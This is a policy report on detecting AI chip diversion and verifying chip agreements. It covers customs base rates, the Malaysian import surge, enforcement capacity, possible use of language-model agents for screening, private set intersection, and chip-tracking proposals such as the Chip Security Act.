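Suppose a customs office screens 1,000,000 shipments of electronics a year, and 200 of them are diversions of AI chips. These numbers are only illustrative. The office's model flags 90% of the diversions, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the honest shipments:

true flags = 200 × 0.90 = 180

false flags = 999,800 × 0.01 = 9,998

share of flags that are right = 180 ÷ (180 + 9,998) = 1.8%

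Officers would have to look into about 57 flags for every diversion they found. Now suppose the office knows which 10,000 shipments contain AI chips, and screens only those. The table compares this with improving the model:

| What the office changes | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 9,998 | 1.8% |
| The model catches 99% of diversions instead of 90% | 198 | 9,998 | 1.9% |
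| The model wrongly flags 0.5% of honest shipments instead of 1% | 180 | 4,999 | 3.5% |
| The model screens only the 10,000 shipments with AI chips | 180 | 98 | 65% |

For 65% of flags to be correct across the full million shipments, the model would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest shipment in 10,000, instead of one in 100. Identifying the goods therefore matters much more than a slightly better model. HS codes won't identify them, since AI servers share their codes with ordinary computers.

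The 65% figure is optimistic, though. If smugglers described 50 of the 200 diverted shipments as something else, the office wouldn't screen those 50. It would miss 65 diversions instead of 20, and 58% of its flags would be right. Legitimate shipments of AI servers also look more like diverted ones than laptop shipments do, so the model would probably flag more of them by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 5% of these legitimate shipments, only 27% of its flags would be right.

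### When a building boom looks like smuggling

The surge in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in early 2025 shows how honest trade can look suspicious. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.877 billion in all of 2024, so the monthly average was about four times as high. The exports began to accelerate right after the United States restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

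But Malaysia was also building data centers quickly. The Economist reported that capacity in the state of Johor, including sites that were planned or under construction, grew from 10 megawatts at the start of 2021 to over 1,500 three years later. If each imported chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, and used 2 kilowatts, including cooling, $6.45 billion would buy 129,000 chips that needed 258 megawatts. Johor's sites could have housed all of them if about a sixth of the reported capacity was ready. The imports were therefore consistent with lawful data center construction, but this doesn't show that the chips went into those buildings.

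Some of what happened became public in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data. They reportedly used Nvidia chips in data centers there to build AI models, which they planned to take home. The chips stayed in Malaysia, where the import records placed them, so a search for re-exports would correctly have found none.

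Other chips did reach China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. Two days after that article appeared in Malaysia, Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers with Nvidia chips, said the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai matched shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026).

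This evidence matches a machine in China to a particular sale, which the Megaspeed comparison did not do. However, Gigabyte shipped those servers months after the spring surge, so they don't show where the $6.45 billion of hardware went. A model that flagged every large Malaysian buyer in April 2025 might have caught some smugglers, along with many companies that were just filling new data centers.

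### Who follows up today

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to check such flags. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 after shipment. If every flag needed a visit, the 10,178 flags in the first example would take the bureau five and a half years at that rate, and the 278 flags in the narrower example would take about eight weeks.

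The bureau is growing, but from a small base. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) reports that its enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal year 2025. For 2026 the unit has $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas, Kessler told Congress in July 2026 (*FY27 BIS Budget*). The administration has asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas for 2027. Kessler said enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle." Kessler had an incentive to say this when asking for money, but the bureau's auditors have also found signs of overload.

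Sources differ on how many of the officials overseas visit buyers. At a hearing in February 2026, a congresswoman said there were only 11, according to IANS's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026). The bureau gave the same number for 2022 and 2023, so her figure may have been out of date. Kessler's 25 may include officials with other duties.

Coverage is especially thin in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's export control officer (ECO) page for Singapore lists eight countries under that office, from Vietnam to New Zealand. These include four of the five countries that the November 2026 chip rule singles out for diversion risk. In 2025 The Economist cited researcher Erich Grunewald as saying that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau's page doesn't list the current number of officers there.

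A check may not happen even after officials select a shipment for one. In fiscal year 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after shipment, or about one in 10,000. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 such checks from 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open, including 23 that had never taken place. Managers learned this from the auditors because their computer system couldn't send reminders about overdue checks.

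The bureau has objected to comparing its checks with all American exports, since most exports are outside its authority or harmless. The objection is fair for the same reason that the first base-rate example improved when the office stopped counting laptops, but it doesn't explain the 23 missing visits.

Another audit shows how often checks chosen by people find something. U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that concerned possible diversion to Russia or Belarus:

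| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable: the goods were there and in proper use | 544 | 80.5% |
| Unfavorable: there were signs of a violation | 38 | 5.6% |
| Unverified: the officer couldn't complete the check | 94 | 13.9% |

The bureau added the last two together and argued that a rate of almost 20% showed the checks were effective. But only the 38 checks had produced signs of a violation. An officer may rate a check as unverified because the buyer doesn't exist, or because a real buyer wouldn't let the officer in. Some favorable ratings could also be wrong, for example if inspectors mistook dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case for real ones. So the specialists chose correctly at least 6% of the time and perhaps 20% or more, which is better than the model in the first example but well below 65%.

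The specialists chose targets largely by hand, searching millions of shipping records with filters and spreadsheets. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, another at shipments up to five years old, and most didn't know or use the bureau's guide to choosing targets. A senior official compared the work to looking for a needle in a haystack. The bureau said it was already working on automated tools, as money allowed.

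Follow-up after a visit is also slow. The bureau opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus in the two years and had closed seven of them. A case generally takes four to five years.

### Could language-model agents do the research?

An agent is a language model that can search databases, read documents and run programs over many steps without a person directing each one. It could take over much of the desk work around a visit. The bureau's process has five steps:

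| Step | What an agent could do | What still needs an official |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a shipment | Search filings, licenses and company registries, and record the reasons for each choice | Approve the check |
| Schedule the visit | Draft letters to the buyer and the local government | Get their cooperation |
| Inspect | Prepare a list of serial numbers and questions | Go there, find the servers and test whether they work |
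| Document | File the photographs, invoices and trip report | Decide the rating |
| Follow up | Open a lead and update the watch list | Decide whether to investigate further |

The fourth step has room for improvement. Auditors examined the files for 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence. Staff later found documents for 79 of these, but for seven they couldn't find any. A model that learns from past checks needs those files, since they show why an officer thought a buyer was honest or not. An agent could keep them complete, although ordinary software could send most of the reminders.

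Huyut's 2026 test of sanctions alerts, described earlier, gives error rates for a simpler version of the research. The models wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people whom the search had flagged, and the best model wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the innocent customers. An agent that did as well on the 10,178 shipping flags would leave 176 true ones and about 42 false ones. Officers would then make only 218 visits, and the flag would be correct in 81% of them.

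That result is unlikely to carry over to chips. Huyut's customers were fictional, and a detail such as a date of birth could often settle whether two records described the same person. In the file on a diverted server, the only false statement may be the buyer's promise to keep it. If an agent instead ruled out 80% of the false flags and wrongly cleared 10% of the true ones, 162 true flags and 2,000 false ones would remain, still more than the bureau's worldwide total of checks in 2025.

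Long investigations also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. In the Swiss registry test described earlier, about 30% of the links a model reported between companies or people and their roles were wrong. An agent that followed several such links to a supposed Chinese owner could easily flag the wrong company. It would need to attach the document behind each link so that an official could check them all before acting.

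A wrongly cleared flag is harder to notice than one wrongly passed on, because nobody visits the buyer afterward. Officials could catch some of these mistakes by visiting a random sample of the buyers the agent cleared. They would also have to give the agent access to confidential filings. At the bureau, some new specialists lack the clearance to search certain export systems and have to work from spreadsheets that colleagues prepare.

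Before anyone traveled, an agent with that access could compare a buyer's orders with its data-center leases, search for matching shipments leaving the country, and check whether the buyer's directors run other companies. But a smuggler can forge a lease, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, so the agent would also need to contact the landlord. Confirming that the servers are in the building and working still takes a visit or a trustworthy signal from the machines.

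### What a false flag costs

For a company, the most direct cost is delay. If officials wrongly held 40 eight-chip servers for a week, and the owner would have rented out each chip for $3 an hour, the owner would lose about $161,000 in rent. The bureau's report lists 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025, but not how many of the detained shipments turned out to be lawful.

Companies also spend money proving that their customers are honest. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) argues that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep the burden manageable. The bureau can put a buyer on its watch list after an unverified check, and it then examines later license applications more closely, even if nobody has shown that the buyer did anything wrong.

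Suspicion can spread from a few companies to a whole country. The license requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule also applies to honest buyers in Malaysia. Under the same rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that the rule could endanger projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI. Singapore responded by defending its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). These risks come from suspicion and new rules, not software mistakes, but careless use of software could add to them.

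Defenders of automated screening can reply that flags only set the order of inspection. If officials can make 200 visits, 9,998 wrongly flagged shipments matter little as long as most of the 200 highest-ranked flags are correct. The Nigerian test partly supports this, because the best model was right about more than 90% of the entries it ranked highest. But fraud was over 100 times as common there as in the million-shipment example, and the model was trained on tens of thousands of confirmed frauds.

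The reply also holds only if officials treat flags that way. Opening a crate at an airport may delay a legitimate shipment by a few hours. But if the same flag leads a bank to refuse a loan or a supplier to cancel an order, the mistake harms the buyer before an inspector arrives.

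## What records would a chip agreement need?

A government that declares its AI chips also runs the customs office that records their arrival. If it wanted to hide 8,000 chips, it could leave them out of both the declaration and the import entries, and the two would still match. A match is therefore much stronger evidence if someone outside the government's control, such as a trading partner, manufacturer or carrier, also keeps a record of the shipments.

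### What a government can falsify alone

The figures in a material balance differ a lot in this respect:

| Figure | Who keeps a copy outside the country | Whose help the government would need to falsify every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | Exporting countries, chip makers, foreign airlines | The exporting government, or sellers who lie to it |
| Re-exports | The country that receives the chips | A government willing to confirm chips that never came |
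| Production | Foreign suppliers of machines and memory | Those suppliers, or nobody if the plant buys at home |
| Retirements | Nobody, unless inspectors watch | Nobody |
| Closing stock | Nobody, unless inspectors visit | Nobody |

An agreement would need witnesses where chips are destroyed at least as much as it needs better customs data, because scrapping is easier to fake than trade. In the earlier worked example, a country should have had 108,000 chips but declared 100,000. Suppose its government moved the other 8,000 to a secret data center and wants its accounts to add up to 100,000. It could cut its import figure from 75,000 to 67,000, but the exporting countries' filings would still add up to 75,000. It could claim another 8,000 re-exports, but then some other country would have to record their arrival. It could more easily claim that it scrapped 10,000 chips last year instead of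 2,000. For that it needs only receipts from recyclers, who are probably domestic companies and can't easily refuse.

The import figure is also less reliable than it appears in the table, because smugglers can deceive an exporting country that would never agree to lie. If 8,000 chips are declared as "adapters" when they leave the United States, as in the Houston case, both countries' records show 67,000 AI chips. The chip maker's sales list could expose this, but only if somebody followed the chips past the first buyer. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips, for example, was reportedly 50,000 too low.

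Whether a manufacturer is independent of the government making the declaration depends on the country. Malaysia's government doesn't control Nvidia's sales list, but China's government could probably falsify Huawei's output and sales figures and the customs records without foreign help. The outside evidence on China would therefore be mainly foreign suppliers' records of what they sold to the chip plants.

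A trading partner may have its own reasons to lie. In an agreement between rivals, the United States could overstate how many chips it had sent to China in order to accuse China of hiding some. A third copy of the record, for example from the Taiwanese plant that made the chips, would help settle that dispute.

### Who can see the records today

Customs offices usually keep individual filings secret, since they show what a company bought and what it paid. American law makes export filings confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national interest. Importers can also ask officials to keep their names out of the ship manifests that data vendors buy. Many customs services have mutual assistance agreements, but these mostly cover requests about particular investigations. Checking a chip declaration would require a routine exchange of every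 relevant filing, or at least of totals like those countries already send to the chemical weapons inspectorate.

Outsiders depend on shipment records that are for sale, which cover only some countries. Bloomberg could compare Megaspeed's imports with its data centers because vendors sell Malaysian and Indonesian records. C4ADS found its 50 diverted shipments on routes through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but chips may also be smuggled through countries that keep their records secret, and such a search would miss those routes.

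Public statistics also arrive late. The United States normally publishes its monthly trade figures about five weeks after the month ends, and some countries send theirs to the UN's Comtrade database more than a year late. In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China within about three weeks. May totals published in early July might help an investigator reconstruct such a diversion, but they would come too late to stop it.

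China is the hardest place to get data from. It publishes trade totals by goods code and partner, but not records of individual shipments. Its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. That autumn, Chinese providers also stopped passing on AIS ship-tracking signals from coastal stations, and the signals available to foreigners from ships in Chinese waters fell by about 90% within weeks. Chips mostly travel by air, so losing AIS matters little for tracking them, but the episode suggests that a verification system shouldn't rely on data that a government can cut off without breaking a commitment.

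### Matching lists without showing them

Governments might share more information if they could compare their lists without revealing them to each other. Suppose the United States has the serial numbers of 75,000 chips it licensed for Malaysia, and Malaysia has the serial numbers of the chips that arrived. Neither wants to show the other its companies' purchases.

A simple approach is to run each serial number through a hash function, which turns it into a string of fixed length. The same number always gives the same string, and nobody can reverse the function, so the two offices could exchange strings and look for matches.

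But serial numbers are easy to guess. A 13-digit number has 10 trillion possible values, and a good graphics card can compute more than 10 billion ordinary hashes a second. One country could therefore hash every possible number in about 17 minutes and match the results against the other country's hashed list to recover its serial numbers. Adding a secret key to the hash keeps out outsiders, but the two offices must share the key, so it doesn't protect them from each other.

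Private set intersection solves this problem by giving each side its own secret. In one common version, the American office hashes each serial number x and raises the result to a secret power a. Malaysia raises what it receives to its own secret power b and sends it back in the same order. It also sends its own hashed numbers, raised to b, and the American office raises those to a. The order of the two steps makes no difference:

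(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

A chip on both lists therefore ends up as the same value. Both offices use arithmetic in which working out the secret power is impractical, so neither can test guesses on its own. If 67,000 values match, the American office knows which 8,000 of its chips Malaysia didn't record. It learns only the number of Malaysia's other chips. If Malaysia shuffles the values before returning them, the American office learns how many chips matched but not which ones. An ordinary laptop could do the calculation in minutes.

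The method has limits that better mathematics wouldn't remove. It needs serial numbers, which American export filings don't contain, and one mistyped digit prevents a match. It also doesn't test whether countries fill in their lists honestly. Malaysia could enter the serial numbers of chips that arrived in March and left in April, so a match would show that somebody had recorded the chips, not that they were still there. A country could also enter invented numbers to find out which ones are on its partner's list, unless the chip maker signed each genuine number.

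In the closest customs-related trial, in the 2010s, Estonia's Tax and Customs Board evaluated a prototype that looked for tax fraud by comparing companies' sales and purchase invoices without revealing them. It used methods related to private set intersection. The task is much like matching an exporter's record with an importer's, but within one country. There is no well-known case of two customs services using private set intersection on live shipments, so it is largely untested whether both can be brought to record the same serial numbers.

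### Following chips from the plant

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, has the most detailed list of possible records. They recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centers, most of which probably hold no AI chips.

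Tracking would start with inspections of the plants. Inspectors would compare a plant's capacity with what it declared, audit its inventory, interview employees and install cameras. This would provide evidence about production that doesn't come from the government.

The companies that handle the chips afterward would keep a chain of custody, recording each transfer and each period in storage. For the GB300 cabinet described earlier, the plant, the tray builder, the Mexican assembler, the distributor and the reseller would each sign for what they received. If the reseller signed for 72 chips and the data center for none, inspectors would know to question those two first. Two companies could still conspire to sign for a delivery that never happened, so someone would have to visit the data center occasionally.

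Scher and Thiergart also suggest shared export controls, with a common list of restricted countries and an international authority that licenses sales to those countries. The authority would then hold a record of these sales that neither the buyer's nor the seller's government wrote. Scher and Thiergart concede that such an arrangement is hard to enforce if a member later decides to break it.

They rate how feasible many such measures are and how long each would take to design and put into practice:

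| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspecting and monitoring chip plants | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips in data centers | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring what enters and leaves data centers | High | Under 2 years |
| An identity built into each chip | High | 1–3 years |
| Location checks by timed signals | High | 2–4 years |
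| Tracking raw materials and components | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Location checks by GPS | Medium | 2–4 years |

"High" means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle. For these ratings, they assume that governments around the world want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted security after September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The table is a reasonable guide to technical feasibility but a poor forecast of what governments will do.

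### A register with notice of resale

Scher and Thiergart describe a register in which owners list their chips and where they keep them, and every sale requires an update with the new owner and location. The register would show transfers that customs records don't, such as a sale from one Malaysian data center to its neighbor.

The update is more useful if both parties report it. Suppose a distributor reports selling 576 chips to a reseller, and the reseller has 14 days to confirm. If the reseller confirms only 504, one 72-chip cabinet is unaccounted for, and the register lists its serial numbers. With serial numbers for every import, the inspectors' count would also be close to the per-unit records in the worked example, which can reveal much smaller diversions than dollar values can.

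A number on a sticker is weak proof of identity, as the hair dryer in the Super Micro case suggests. Scher and Thiergart say that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheater. They propose a secret key stored inside the chip, or a "physical unclonable function", which uses tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but it is unclear how well it would resist tampering by a government with a laboratory.

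### Chips that answer timed signals

A chip with a secret key can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip declared to be in Johor responds to a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it can't be more than 900 km from the server. The Chinese mainland is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore at its closest, so a response from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A cheater can delay a response, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't send one faster than light. A fast response is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only be due to a busy network.

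All of this depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracted it from a chip in Shanghai, a cheap computer in Johor could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable governments, and that more secure ones would take at least two years.

The chips must also be switched on and connected to the internet to respond. Megaspeed's missing chips couldn't have responded if they were in boxes in a warehouse, or if they were running offline in China. To tell these cases apart, inspectors would have to open some boxes and plug the chips in.

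### What the current rules record

Governments have begun to create some of these records for export control. None of the three measures below resulted from an agreement with China, and in each case one government or its companies hold the new records.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's permit rule | In force since July 2025 | A permit application before American AI chips leave or pass through |
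| US November 2026 rule | In force since November 19 | License applications for five more countries, and reports on exempt sales |
| US Chip Security Act | Not yet law | Audits, attestations or location signals, and perhaps a central record of chips and users |

Malaysia requires companies to give 30 days' notice before they export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. These notices would provide the outgoing figure that the Megaspeed comparison lacked, at least for traders who obey the rule. But the rule creates no record of chips that enter Malaysia and stay, so the government still has to get the import figure from ordinary customs entries.

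The American rule adds records for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster notes that the license requirement applies to transfers within these countries as well as shipments to them, so a lawful sale between two Malaysian data centers would now usually create a record with the U.S. government. If the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in the United States, that record is a report instead of a license application. A lawful re-export from Malaysia may also appear in both governments' records, and software could easily find a Malaysian permit without the American license it needs.

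The rule's provision on rented computing could also help show who uses the chips. It requires a license for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data center providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. That is about 758 H200 chips at 15,840 units each, or about 95 eight-chip servers. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings.

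To know whether it is over the limit, an operator has to add up what each customer uses and find out who owns the customer. The rule requires "robust due diligence" on ownership (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The details may change, because the Commerce Department is taking comments until January 19.

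The rule's purpose also limits its use for an agreement. It came out the day President Trump left on a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) presents it as the Commerce Department's effort to look tough after reports that the department had ignored smuggling. China has little reason to trust files that its rival collects for enforcement and doesn't share.

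### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would go further if it passes. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee sent it to the full House in March 2026, soon after the Super Micro arrests (Kozlowskyj, 2026, *AI Chip Smuggling*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed that plan on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. The Act's chances look good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but the final text was not yet public on December 4.

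The best guide to its contents is a version from June, which Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-center chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The options include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
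- periodic attestations by an American-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another reliable company that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by timed signals.

Attestations, audits and timed signals would produce very different evidence. An attestation is close to another declaration because the company may be vouching for its own chips, although it would have to satisfy Commerce that it had kept continuous control of them. An audit adds a check by someone else, and a timed signal provides a measurement.

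The June text would also let Commerce record each exported chip's location and current end user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information. This would cover much of the register that Scher and Thiergart propose, but keeping the record would be optional because the text uses "may" rather than "shall". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman has no legal training, as the post says, but reads that clause correctly.

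Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, which gives a cheater time to prepare. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since prosecutors allege that the defendants had dummy servers ready for the inspectors. Another complaint is that the deadlines are too long. If the Act became law this month, basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and improved ones until about the end of 2030. These are the latest dates allowed, so Commerce could act sooner.

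The reporting duty seems to have weakened during the negotiations. The March version that Rehman quotes required companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June version, the final rule only "may include" such a duty. Commerce could also waive any requirement that unduly burdened American competitiveness, subject to further conditions.

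The most important gap for an international agreement is that the Act exempts chips in the United States. Any partner would want to check the American stock too, which these records would not cover.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

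Other evidence also supports Foster. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts agreed with him that the technology was readily available. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, says working prototypes already run on H100s. It also points out that the trade associations want proof at global scale before a law requires deployment, which makes the proof hard to get.

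Both sides may be right about different opponents. Alphabet is protecting its own chips from thieves, so nobody in charge of the data center is trying to fool the system. A smuggler has more time with the chip, and a government can hire a laboratory to extract the chip's key. The June text wouldn't let Commerce require hardware changes for location checks, so the checks would have to rely on whatever security the chips already had. That may be enough to make smuggling more expensive, but it is a weak basis for trusting a hostile government's declaration.

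Cost is a weaker objection to software than to inspections. Chips already send their operators data on temperature and power use, so the Center for AI Safety expects a location check to require little technical change. Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track chips for American government audits. This is some evidence that the burden is manageable. But Nvidia would run the software that tracks its own customers, and the Megaspeed case showed why an outsider should be able to check the results.

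### Distrust, secrecy and old chips

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in its chips (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a related concern in the US, warning that attackers could use a flaw in the proposed mechanism to locate or even disable chips in sensitive American systems.

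Supporters reply that the Act isn't meant to create a shutdown switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft avoided one, and the June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require one. The Center for AI Safety points out that sites keeping their chips offline could be audited instead.

These replies address the American concern better than the Chinese one. Foster plans another bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the license would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This is close to what the Chinese regulator feared. By July, Beijing had already denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). For an agreement with China, Scher and Thiergart suggest that experts from each country examine the chip designs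 and test randomly chosen chips for hidden features. Until both sides trusted the result, inspectors could count chips by hand.

Companies also have good reason to keep their records secret, since competitors could use a register to see who was building what. Private set intersection could keep most entries hidden, and a timed signal gives only a chip's rough location. Some countries' privacy laws restrict sending data abroad. The June text directs Commerce to propose ways of applying the rules in those countries.

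Chips already sold are the hardest to bring into the system. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the world had millions of AI chips and no central list of them. New software might add location checks to some, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. The Act requires a mechanism when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a chip that stays with its owner in Malaysia might never need one. Inspectors would have to build the first inventory from sales records and visits.

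Unregistered old chips become a smaller share of a country's total as it buys more registered ones. In the worked example, the country starts with 40,000 old chips and imports 75,000 a year. If every import were registered, unregistered chips would be 35% of the total after one year and 21% after two, even if the country didn't scrap or export any. Those 40,000 chips would still be enough for a serious violation by Baker's standard of 10,000 to 100,000.
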